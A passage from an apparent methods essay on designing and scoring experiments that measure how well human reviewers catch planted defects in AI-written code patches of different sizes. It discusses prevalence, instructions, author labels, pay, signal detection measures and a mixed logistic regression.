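Every reviewer gets three patches, one of each size. One has a local defect, one has a delocalised defect and one is clean. Across the nine groups, each feature appears once in every combination of size and defect. With ten reviewers in each group, 90 people would produce 30 reviews of every combination, ten for each feature. Reviewers may improve with practice or get tired, so the order of the three patches should vary at random within each group.

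Each person has to read 1,050 changed lines across three reviews. Participants in di Biase and colleagues' study took about 14 minutes to review roughly 100 lines, and at that pace the three reviews would take about two and a half hours. Giving each reviewer only one patch would shorten the sessions, but the experiment would then need 270 people for the same number of reviews.

### What else changes when a patch grows

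The nested design keeps the defect the same, but several other things can change with the size of the patch, including the defect's position. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files, with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last. About half saw these two files swapped.

One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at exactly level 2, although the comment above it included them. When this defect was in the first file, 61% of participants found it, compared with 36% when it was in the last. The other defect was a missing `break`, a command that stops the program from running on into the next case. For this one, the rates were 52% in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.35).

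If the seeded defect moves from the first file to the last as the patch grows, experimenters could mistake an effect of position for an effect of size. They can prevent this by putting the faulty file first, in the middle and last equally often at every patch size, but they then have to prepare three times as many versions.

Adding code without adding defects also makes defects rarer. One defect in 50 lines is a rate of 20 per thousand lines, while one in 800 is 1.25 per thousand. Someone who has read 500 lines without finding anything may start to skim, even if the code is easy. Experimenters could test for this with another 800-line version that has 16 defects, which restores the original rate, and score only the defect that also appears in the small patch. If reviewers still miss that defect more often than in the small patch, the rarity of defects isn't the whole explanation.

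Each of the 15 extra defects has to pass the same checks as the first, and the resulting patch is unusual. A reviewer who has found six mistakes may well send it back without reading the rest. Adding only one or two defects would take less work and make the patch less strange, but would only partly restore the rate. In *First Come First Served*, finding one of the two defects had no detectable effect on finding the other (p = 0.89), which is mildly reassuring.

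A fixed time limit also leaves less time per line as patches grow. With 40 minutes per patch, reviewers would have 48 seconds per line for a 50-line version and three seconds for an 800-line version. Scaling the limit with length would fix this, but if 50 lines get ten minutes, 800 lines get 160, and tiredness alone may lower detection by the end.

Having no time limit is simpler and closer to ordinary work, but reviewers may choose to spend less time per line on long patches. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines, a sign of falling attention in practice.

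An experiment with no time limit measures the whole effect of patch size, including any decision by reviewers to hurry. Setting a time limit proportional to patch size comes closer to measuring how hard the defect is to find for someone who takes equal care with every line. On a limited budget, it would be sensible to make the untimed experiment the main test and run a smaller one with proportional limits.

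Long patches may also drive participants away. In *First Come First Served*, 372 people opened the experiment, but only 106 finished it and took it seriously enough to be counted. The paper kept its code change short partly to avoid losing more participants. If the least patient reviewers give up on the 800-line patches, those who remain will be unusually careful, and detection will appear to fall less than it does. Paying people for completed sessions should help, but the budget will then cover fewer reviewers.

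The added code may be too easy to review. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested AI models by moving the same vulnerable lines to different positions in files of different sizes, and reported that suitable padding was hard to find. If the experimenters padded the refund patch with 750 lines of generated settings, human reviewers would probably skip them, and the experimenters could wrongly conclude that size makes no difference.

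It is better to start with the largest version than to pad a small one. The author model writes the complete 800-line feature, and the experimenters cut it down to smaller features that still work, so all the extra code in the larger versions has a purpose. They should also compare branching per hundred lines, in case the part they kept is much denser than the parts they removed. Cutting takes more work than padding because each version needs its own requirements and tests. Many features also can't be cut up so neatly.

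Finally, a large feature can contain defects that a small one can't. In the 800-line version, the letter might state the refund before tax while the payment code sends the amount after tax. The 50-line version has no letter, so it can't contain this defect. If the experimenters planted whatever defect seemed typical of each size, they would change the defect along with the size. If they planted only cutoff errors, they would learn nothing about contradictions between distant parts of a feature. They could use the cutoff error for the detection curve and separately test a few defects that only large features can contain. The separate tests would show how often reviewers miss such defects, but not that size was the reason, because there would be no small patch for comparison.

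Long patches may also contain more natural defects, which could distract reviewers from the planted one. Experimenters have to find and fix these before the experiment, and separately count any that reviewers discover later.

### Comparing author models

So far, the same author model has written every patch. A newer model may write longer code for the same task, which could make a defect harder to find, or clearer code, which could make it easier to find. It may also make subtler mistakes of its own. These effects could cancel out, so a simple comparison of two models could show no difference even if the individual effects are large.

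To separate them, the experimenters give both models the same specification and plant the cutoff error in patches that pass all the tests. The altered line may look different between the two models' patches if the models wrote the rule differently.

They can then compare the models in two ways. If they leave size free, reviewers see whatever length each model chose. To hold size fixed, the experimenters collect many patches from each model and use only those of, say, 180 to 220 lines. Suppose the detection rates came out like this:

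| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Size left free | 60% (typically 200 lines) | 45% (typically 500 lines) |
| Size held near 200 lines | 60% | 58% |

Reviewers' detection rate is 15 percentage points lower for the newer model's patches when patch size is allowed to vary, but only two points lower when size is held equal. The newer model's longer patches, and whatever else varies with length, would therefore explain most of the difference. If the gap had stayed at 15 points, length couldn't be the main cause, and the experimenters would have to examine branching, distance or code style.

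If the newer model usually writes 500-line patches, holding size at 200 lines selects atypical patches that may be unusually simple. Telling the model to write 200 lines can also distort the patches, since it might leave out error handling or squeeze several steps into one line. Comparing patches without fixing their size is therefore a better guide to what reviewers will face, and the fixed-size comparison is useful mainly for explaining the results.

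*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) recommends comparing human-written and AI-written pull requests that share a repository, language and task type and are similar in size. The same matching makes sense when comparing two AI models. The experimenters also need many specifications and several patches from each model, because otherwise one unusual patch could determine the result. Adding a second author model to the nine-group plan would double the number of patches from 27 to 54.

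Neither comparison can show whether the newer model's own mistakes are subtler, because the experimenters planted equivalent defects in both models' code. Testing that would require natural defects, which a good model rarely produces. If it produced a usable one in 2% of tasks, the experimenters would need to give it about 2,500 tasks to collect 50.

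## What reviewers are told, shown and allowed to do

Two research teams could give the insurer's 800-line patch to equally skilled reviewers and get very different detection rates because their instructions differed. Reviewers asked whether the refunds are right will probably catch the `<= 30` error more often than those simply asked for a review. Several experiments have kept the code the same and changed only the instructions or the information provided with it, and some of the effects were large.

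### Asking for a review or asking for a flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review a Java patch of about 140 lines that dealt with employees' vacation days. They hid the purpose of the study and planted one of two security flaws. One version was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack, because it put a user's text straight into a database command and so let an attacker change the command. In the other version, employees could buy a negative number of vacation days, and the program would credit them with money.

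In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative number. The researchers then warned that the patch contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative number, while the remaining 60 still missed the flaw.

The people who looked again had more time as well as a warning, and no group took a second look without a warning. But more time alone is unlikely to explain the 20 extra detections, because the patch also contained an ordinary bug that 70 people had missed the first time, and nobody reported it on the second look. The warning also had a drawback, since in eight explanations for missing the negative number, reviewers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

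Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, compared separate groups instead. They asked 150 developers to review a 160-line patch with two flaws. It wrote private account details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions, while another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues:

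| Flaw | No special instructions | Security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Private details in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Both flaws combined | 8 of 66 (12%) | 44 of 82 (54%) |

According to the paper's abstract, the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of detection, meaning detections divided by misses, rose about eightfold, from 8/58 without the instruction to 44/38 with it. The detection rate rose about 4.4 times, from 12% to 54%.

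The other 76 reviewers received the security instructions plus a checklist, with either 22 questions or seven chosen to fit the patch. Both checklists included questions relevant to the planted flaws, yet these reviewers did about as well as those with the instructions alone (46% for the log and 63% for MD5). Several who missed MD5 said they hadn't known it was weak, so a question directing them to the right line would not have been enough.

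Very low or very high detection rates make it hard to measure the effect of patch size. If only 3% of reviewers catch a defect in a 50-line patch, detection can hardly fall further at 800 lines. If the request mentions refunds, reviewers can search for that word and skip most of the patch, so detection may stay high at any length.

A reasonable compromise is to ask reviewers to judge whether the patch meets its written requirements and to report anything that would make it behave incorrectly. The detection rate will probably still be higher than in everyday review, where people often concentrate on things like structure and readability. Some reviewers without special instructions in Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment said they had done the same.

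### Comments already on the patch

Reviewers often see a patch after a colleague has commented on it. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether a comment about one bug affects which other bugs reviewers find. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two Java patches. Both patches had three seeded bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs, and the researchers checked whether they found the other one.

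In one patch, the similar bugs were missing checks for `null`, Java's marker for an absent value, which can crash a program. With the comment, 13 of 21 reviewers (62%) found the other missing check, compared with 2 of 17 (12%) without it. Some who missed it said they normally assume the code won't receive an invalid value. In the other patch, the similar bugs were mishandled corner cases, which reviewers tend to look for anyway. The comment made no clear difference there, as 10 of 22 reviewers found the second bug with the comment and 8 of 25 did without it.

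Spadini and colleagues found no significant sign that a comment distracts reviewers from other types of bug, but their groups were too small to rule it out. In the patch with the missing checks, 14 of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't.

An experimenter should therefore remove all earlier comments, including any from an AI reviewer. A comment elsewhere in the insurer's patch about whether a `<=` should be a `<` could easily lead reviewers to the refund error. Removing the comments makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, because people at work learn from each other's comments.

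### Who reviewers think wrote the code

A label saying that AI wrote a patch could make reviewers more suspicious or more trusting. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Everyone reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which had seeded bugs. Each piece came with a sentence saying whether its author had used AI to help write it, and with the author's title, either Level 1 (a junior grade) or Principal. The researchers assigned these labels at random.

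The AI label had no detectable effect. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.03 standard deviations lower with the label, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. The Principal title raised competence ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.15, even though the code was the same.

Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments, which neither label changed, but not whether the comments identified the seeded bugs, so these outcomes don't give a detection rate. Two reviewers who each leave three comments count the same, even if one caught every bug and the other only discussed variable names. Reviewers who think better of a senior author's code may also check it less carefully, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

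Two earlier studies summarised by Butler and colleagues did find a penalty. In *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (Gai, Hou and Tu, 2025), reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) found that software engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written.

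These results may not conflict. The penalty in Gai and colleagues' study came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. Huang and colleagues did their study before modern language models, and their label presented the machine as the sole author rather than a person's assistant. Papotti and colleagues' label named a security tool as the source. A label that leads to more rejections could raise detections and false alarms together without making reviewers more accurate.

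It is also unclear how many of the Microsoft engineers noticed the AI label. In optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. The researchers did ask about the author's level, but only 48% of answers matched the title shown, apparently because people gave their own opinion of the author. A better question would be, "What did the description say about the use of AI?"

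The simplest choice is to tell all reviewers truthfully that an AI model wrote the code. The patches should carry no human author's name, title or photograph. An eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite found that every participant looked at the author's picture, although only 2% said they had. If the experiment compares AI models, it should also hide their names, because reviewers may trust a newer model for its reputation. Since all reviewers are told the same thing, the experiment can't show whether knowing that an AI wrote the code affects how they review it.

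### When half the patches contain a defect

Reviewers may search harder when defects are common. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

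Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. A HealthManagement.org article, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a laboratory test with targets in half the images is a very different task from screening.

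How much of this carries over to code depends on why people miss rare targets. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three explanations from earlier research: people stop searching too soon, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or press the wrong button. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a fourth in its title. Button errors hardly matter in code review, where people write comments and can revise them. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses fell readily when people could correct a hasty answer. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later attempts to reduce the effect have often failed, so button errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

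Code reviewers could easily stop early or lose concentration, especially in long patches. A reviewer who expects a defect may keep reading an 800-line patch until they find it, while one who has approved twenty good patches in a row may give up halfway. If so, an experiment with many defective patches would overestimate detection at every patch size, and might also underestimate how much detection falls as patches grow.

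The luggage figures shouldn't be used to correct a code-review result, though. A knife is recognizable on sight, but a reviewer can look straight at `<= 30` and not see a problem. People in visual search experiments also typically perform several hundred searches, enough to learn how rare the targets are. Someone who reviews three patches has little chance to learn this and will rely more on the instructions and their guess about the study's purpose.

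In the nine-group plan for the insurer's patches, 180 of the 270 reviews are of defective patches. If only a tenth of the reviews were of defective patches, the experimenters would need 1,800 reviews to get the same 180. If the same 90 people did them all, each would have to read about 7,000 changed lines, which would take roughly 16 hours at the pace in di Biase and colleagues' study. At a rate of one in a hundred, the experimenters would need 18,000 reviews.

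A smaller experiment could at least test whether reviewers miss more defects when defects are rare. Two groups would each review ten 50-line patches, ending with the same defective one. Four of the first nine patches would also be defective for one group, while the other group would see nine clean ones. If the group that had seen only clean patches caught the final defect less often, that would show an effect of rarity, though ten patches may be too few to produce the full effect.

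In the main experiment, reviewers should know that only some patches have defects, but not what proportion. At the end, the experimenters can ask each reviewer what proportion they expected. They should not reveal whether any answers were right until then. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback, and it also increased false alarms. An experiment with many defective patches and a score after each patch would create much the same conditions.

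### Time and pay

Reviewers with less time probably detect fewer defects, but records of everyday work are poor evidence of how strong the effect is. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect when the review took longer. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also links long review queues to changes that later prove defective. However, busy teams may differ in other ways, and a review can stay open for days while nobody reads the code.

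In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues timed reviews of a single patch. Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the private details in the log, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither link was clear for the use of MD5. That would make sense if extra time helps reviewers follow code but doesn't help when they lack a fact they need. But the researchers didn't assign review times at random, so the more conscientious reviewers may simply have spent longer.

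Reviewers need guidance about speed even without a time limit. Spadini and colleagues asked people to find as many defects as possible while spending as little time as possible. These goals conflict, and a reviewer might balance them differently for 50 lines than for 800. It would be clearer to ask reviewers to take as long as they would at work before approving the patch. The experimenters should record the time spent on each patch and any interruptions.

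These studies have offered small rewards. Braz and colleagues, in both of their experiments, and Spadini and colleagues, in theirs, gave $5 to charity for each valid participant. Butler and colleagues offered a draw for four $50 gift cards. Some of their engineers left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment. That rule would be risky in a detection experiment, because a reviewer of a clean patch would have to find something to say and might raise a false alarm.

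A fixed fee for three patches would tempt reviewers to hurry, especially on the 800-line patch, so the payment scheme might cause some of the fall in detection. Hourly pay with a generous maximum reduces this problem, although a few people may work slowly to earn more.

It seems best to pay reviewers for their time, without bonuses. A bonus for each defect found would encourage guessing, and a penalty for false alarms might discourage reviewers from reporting real doubts. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. Reviewers in the experiment would then not face the consequences they face at work, where a missed defect can hurt their own team and a slow review can delay a colleague.

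### Knowing the codebase and running the code

Reviewers at work usually know something about the program they are reviewing. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* reports more defects after release when reviewers were less familiar with the project. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* found that reviewers caught more security defects when they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work. But they caught fewer in files that had already been changed many times, perhaps because those files were more complicated.

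Most controlled experiments remove this advantage. Braz et al. and Spadini et al. both avoided code from existing projects so that nobody would already know it. This makes comparisons between people fairer, but it may exaggerate how hard delocalised defects are to find. An insurer's own engineer might remember that the refund cutoff is in a settings file, while a newcomer would have to discover that the file exists.

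Using the insurer's engineers would be more realistic, but there may not be 90 of them, and the result might apply only to that company. A compromise is to hire outside reviewers, give them all the same introduction to the program, and have them make a small practice change to it. After an hour of practice, they would still know the program less well than engineers who had worked on it for years, so the detection rates would be those of reviewers fairly new to a project.

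Reviewers should also be able to open files that the patch doesn't change. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), traditional review tools don't show how a change may affect the code that depends on it, so reviewers rely on intuition and incomplete knowledge. If reviewers in the experiment saw only the diff, they might miss a defect because they couldn't see the evidence for it, not because the patch was too complex.

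Letting reviewers run the code could erase the gap between local and delocalised defects, even if people find the delocalised ones much harder to spot by reading. A reviewer who reads "fewer than 30 days" in the insurer's rules can run the refund function with exactly 30 days left and see that it returns zero. The test gives the same result whether the cutoff is on the line above or in another file.

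Larger patches may also be harder to run. The 50-line version needs only a few numbers as input, but the 800-line version may need customer records and a working letter system. If the experimenters set all of this up in advance, they remove a difficulty that reviewers might face at work, but if they don't, some reviewers will spend the session on installation problems.

In 2022, Braz and colleagues told reviewers to assume that the code compiled and all tests passed. The main experiment here could also show reviewers the visible tests and their results, but not let them run the code. This would measure what reviewers can find by reading, although some would trust the tests too much. In a study by Spadini and colleagues, several participants who missed a bug said they had assumed that the tests covered all the corner cases.

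### A recommended set of conditions

The choices below suit an experiment whose main purpose is to compare detection across patch sizes. Every group should work under the same conditions.

| Condition | Recommended choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Check the patch against its written requirements and report incorrect behaviour | The divided attention of everyday review |
| Earlier comments | None | Help from colleagues |
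| Author label | "Written by an AI model" on every patch, with no model name | Any measure of the label's effect |
| Defective patches | Two-thirds, with the proportion undisclosed and no feedback until the end | The rarity of defects in ordinary work |
| Time | No limit, with time recorded | Control over time per line |
| Pay | Hourly, up to a generous maximum, with no bonuses | The consequences of mistakes and delays |
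| Codebase | New to everyone, with the same introduction and access to all files | Long experience with the project |
| Running code | Not allowed, but visible test results provided | Defects that reviewers would find by trying inputs |
| Web searches | Allowed, but no AI assistants | Control over what people look up |

If the budget allows a second version of the experiment, the most useful condition to change is probably whether reviewers can run the code. Suppose detection fell from 60% on 50-line patches to 30% on 800-line patches when reviewers could only read the code, but stayed near 60% when they could also run it. Running the code would then be a practical way to cope with larger patches. If detection fell just as far in both versions, letting reviewers run the code would not be enough, and smaller patches would be a more promising remedy.

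## Scoring reviews and estimating the change in detection

Suppose 90 reviewers have finished the insurer's patches. Someone has to decide which reviews caught the `<= 30` error. A lenient scoring rule can give a detection rate almost twice as high as a strict one. The analyst then has to separate the effect of patch size from differences between reviewers and between patches, and from changes in how readily people object.

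### Four ways to catch a defect

A reviewer can reject the patch, point to the faulty code, explain what is wrong with it, or fix it. The invented reviews below all concern the same defective patch:

| Review | Rejects | Right place | Explains | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too long, please split it up." Rejected. | Yes | No | No | No |
| On the `<= 30` line: "Give this number a name." Approved. | No | Yes | No | No |
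| "With exactly 30 days left, customers lose a refund the rules give them. Rare, so fine for now." Approved. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Replace this with the refund function from home insurance." Rejected. | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, by luck |
| "Should be `< 30`, because the rules say fewer than 30." Rejected. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues recorded fault locations and diagnoses separately in their debugging study, *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* *How Developers Debug Software*, which describes the same dataset, reports that 12 professional engineers spent a month in total locating, explaining and fixing 27 real bugs. Those engineers were working on known bugs, whereas a code reviewer also has to decide whether to reject the patch.

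Rejection and explanation can differ a great deal, as Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found with AI reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. AI agents had written the patches for Django, a framework for building websites. The researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong. All 55 had passed the usual tests, and nearly all failed stricter ones that the reviewers didn't see.

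At high effort, Haiku accepted 28 of the 55 wrong patches. In 16 of those 28 reviews, its comments named the defect. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as detection:

| What counts as detection | Haiku at high effort (55 reviews) | All models and efforts (495 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the patch | 27 (49%) | 205 (41%) |
| Naming the defect, whatever the verdict | 33 (60%) | 257 (52%) |
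| Rejecting the patch and naming the defect | 17 (31%) | 146 (29%) |

Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. The models had instructions to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Opus later judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report did not require the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Claude models also decided which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked their decisions, so the exact counts are uncertain.

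An experiment with human reviewers should probably score detection mainly by whether the reviewer explains the defect. A review counts as a detection if the reviewer states when the patch goes wrong and what happens then, whether or not they approve the patch. A specific correction such as "should be `< 30`" can also count, because it is hard to write without understanding the error. The experimenters should report rejections separately, since a defect may still reach customers if the reviewer explains it but approves the patch.

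Some comments will fall between a detection and a miss, such as "check what happens at 30 days". Shen and colleagues scored a comment as partial if it identified the right condition or piece of code but didn't state the consequence. Their results changed little when they counted partial matches as full ones. A human experiment could count partial matches as misses in the main analysis and as detections in a second one.

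The scoring rules also have to cover unfinished reviews. The Claude models gave 15 unusable verdicts in 810 reviews. The researchers counted these as rejections and then, as a check, as acceptances. In a human experiment, the experimenters could count abandoned reviews as misses, repeat the analysis without them, and report both results. They should set all the rules before seeing any data, so that they can't choose whichever rate suits their argument.

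### Real defects that nobody planted

Reviewers will also report defects that the experimenters didn't plant, and some of these reports will be right. The Claude models rejected correct patches 27 times, and according to the AI graders, 24 of these rejections described a real defect. In 18 of the 24, Django's official fix had the same defect. Of the other six, five described a defect outside what the bug report asked for, and one described a defect within it. Of the remaining three rejections, one described a defect that didn't occur, and the graders couldn't verify the other two.

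Benchmarks for AI reviewers can give credit for such findings. *CR-Bench* (2026) sorts comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports one rate for known defects detected and another for comments that a programmer could act on.

When a human reviewer reports an unexpected problem, the experimenters can put the report through the same checks that a seeded defect had to pass. If they can write a test that fails because of the problem, and the problem contradicts a written requirement, the reviewer has found a natural defect. Otherwise, the report is a false alarm. A comment that only asks for a better variable name is neither, because the reviewer isn't claiming that the program misbehaves.

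When a supposedly clean patch is confirmed to contain a natural defect, it is fairer to remove the patch from the clean set for everyone who reviewed it than to excuse only those who reported the defect. Suppose 30 people review such a patch, six report a defect, and four of the six describe the real one. Excusing those four would lower the false-alarm rate from 20% to 7%, but the 24 people who reported nothing would still get credit for approving a clean patch, although they had missed a real defect.

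Even then, the experimenters would have found the mistake only because somebody objected. Shen and colleagues warn against rechecking only the patches on which a reviewer disagreed with the label, a practice known as discrepant analysis, because every correction then favours the reviewers. They instead rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules, which moved eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. They made these changes after the reviews were in, so they also published the results under the old labels. A human experiment can avoid most of this trouble by searching every clean patch equally hard before the first review.

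### Blinding and checking the graders

A grader who expects detection to fall with patch size may judge a vague comment more harshly if it comes from an 800-line patch. The experimenters should therefore hide the patch size and the reviewer's name, shuffle the comments, and remove line numbers, since a reference to "line 643" reveals that the patch is large. Each grader then sees one comment at a time, next to a record of the seeded defect's location, trigger and effect.

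Graders who decide whether an unexpected report is real shouldn't know whether the patch was supposed to be clean. To hide this, Shen and colleagues mixed the 27 rejections of correct patches with 27 rejections of wrong ones. Of the 27 rejections of wrong patches, the graders found that 24 reported a real defect within the scope of the bug report. In five of those 24, the reviewer had named a different defect from the one on record. A score based only on the recorded defect therefore gives reviewers too little credit.

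Two people should grade every review independently, with a third to settle disagreements without knowing who gave which score. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 reviews and each scores 60 as detections. By chance, they would agree on 52% of reviews, both scoring a detection 36% of the time and no detection 16% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.79. In the Claude study, kappa was only 0.20 on whether a false alarm went beyond the purpose of the patch, so the study's count of such false alarms is very uncertain.

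High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, because they may share a misunderstanding, especially if both are AI models from the same family. The nine-group plan produces only 180 reviews of defective patches, few enough for people to grade them all. The experimenters could also mix in some invented reviews with an obvious correct score, like those in the first table, to check whether the graders apply the rules as intended.

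### Separating good judgement from readiness to object

A detection rate can also change because reviewers have become more or less willing to object. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still tell good items from bad ones but have grown more reluctant to call an item faulty, so efforts to help them see faults better would fail.

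Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two things separately. Applied to code review, it assumes that every patch arouses some suspicion and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a certain threshold. Suspicion varies along a bell curve for clean patches and along another for defective ones, with a higher average for the defective ones if reviewers can tell them apart. The theory summarises performance in two numbers:

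d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of reviews of defective patches in which the reviewer objects, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for clean patches. The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60%, −0.25 for 40% and −1.28 for 10%.

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if reviewers can't tell defective patches from clean ones. The second number, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to object and negative for those who object readily.

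These invented results show why an experiment needs both rates:

| | 50-line patches | 800-line patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who object to a defective patch | 60% | 60% |
| Reviewers who object to a clean patch | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | about 1.53 | about 0.51 |
| c | about 0.51 | 0 |

Reviewers are much worse at telling good code from bad when patches are large, with a d′ two-thirds lower than for small patches. They still object to 60% of defective patches at both sizes, but only because they are more inclined to object to any large patch, defective or not. An experiment that counted any objection as a detection and included no clean patches would therefore find no effect of size.

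We can roughly estimate how many reviewers found the defect by assuming that those who missed it still objected as often as they would to a clean patch. In the small patches, about 56% would have found it, since 56% plus a tenth of the remaining 44% is about 60%. In the large patches, only 33% would have. Scoring that required reviewers to explain their objections would measure this drop directly.

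*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI models that checked restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations broke one of the customer's criteria, and a visible review always revealed the problem. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work, and whether each customer review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. As the claims became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The hit rate did not show this change, since it stayed between 99% and 100% across five models.

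For d′, a hit should mean that the reviewer reported a defect, whether or not it was the seeded one. If hits required the correct explanation, a reviewer who invented a defect in every patch would score no hits and 100% false alarms, and would seem worse than someone guessing at random. Chen and colleagues therefore counted separately the catches that named the broken criterion, which were 98% of the total. Code-review studies can likewise report d′ beside the detection rate, which still counts only catches with a correct explanation.

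The same method can test whether an intervention has improved people's ability to discriminate or only made them more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes training in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, a mix that could have simply taught them to answer "AI" more often. After the training, d′ was 0.36 higher, while c had moved only slightly (p = 0.23). In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID checks, the low-prevalence effect appeared in c instead, with no detectable change in d′.

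A d′ based on few clean patches is unreliable. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the formula gives no finite value, because z of zero is minus infinity. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Suppose reviewers object in 12 of 20 reviews of defective patches and in none of 10 reviews of clean ones. The corrected rates are 12.5/21 and 0.5/11, and d′ is about 1.93. A single false alarm would lower it to 1.34.

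In the nine-group plan, each reviewer sees only one clean patch, which is far too few to estimate d′ for each person. The experimenters therefore have to combine reviewers, which gives them 30 reviews of clean patches at each size. Simply pooling the reviews tends to understate d′ if reviewers have different thresholds for reporting a defect. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel regression, which can allow for such differences.

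According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the threshold only if both bell curves are equally wide, and the analyst can't check this from yes-or-no answers. The analyst can check it from ratings, so reviewers might also rate from 1 to 6 how sure they are that the patch has a defect. This takes a few seconds and gives the analyst several thresholds to compare instead of one.

### The regression behind the detection curve

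A detection curve needs an estimate of how much detection changes with size, after allowing for the fact that some reviewers are better than others and some patches are harder than others. A mixed logistic regression does this. Using only the reviews of defective patches, it estimates p, the probability that the reviewer explains the defect:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × delocalised + β₃ × size × delocalised + reviewer + patch

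The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of detection. A 70% chance, for example, means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The regression uses the logarithm of the odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while the logarithm has no limits. Each term on the right does a separate job:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The starting level: a local defect in a 50-line patch |
| β₁ × size | The effect of each doubling in length. Size is 0 at 50 lines, 2 at 200 and 4 at 800 |
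| β₂ × delocalised | The difference that delocalisation makes at 50 lines. "Delocalised" is 1 for a delocalised defect and 0 for a local one |
| β₃ × size × delocalised | How much more, or less, each doubling matters for a delocalised defect |
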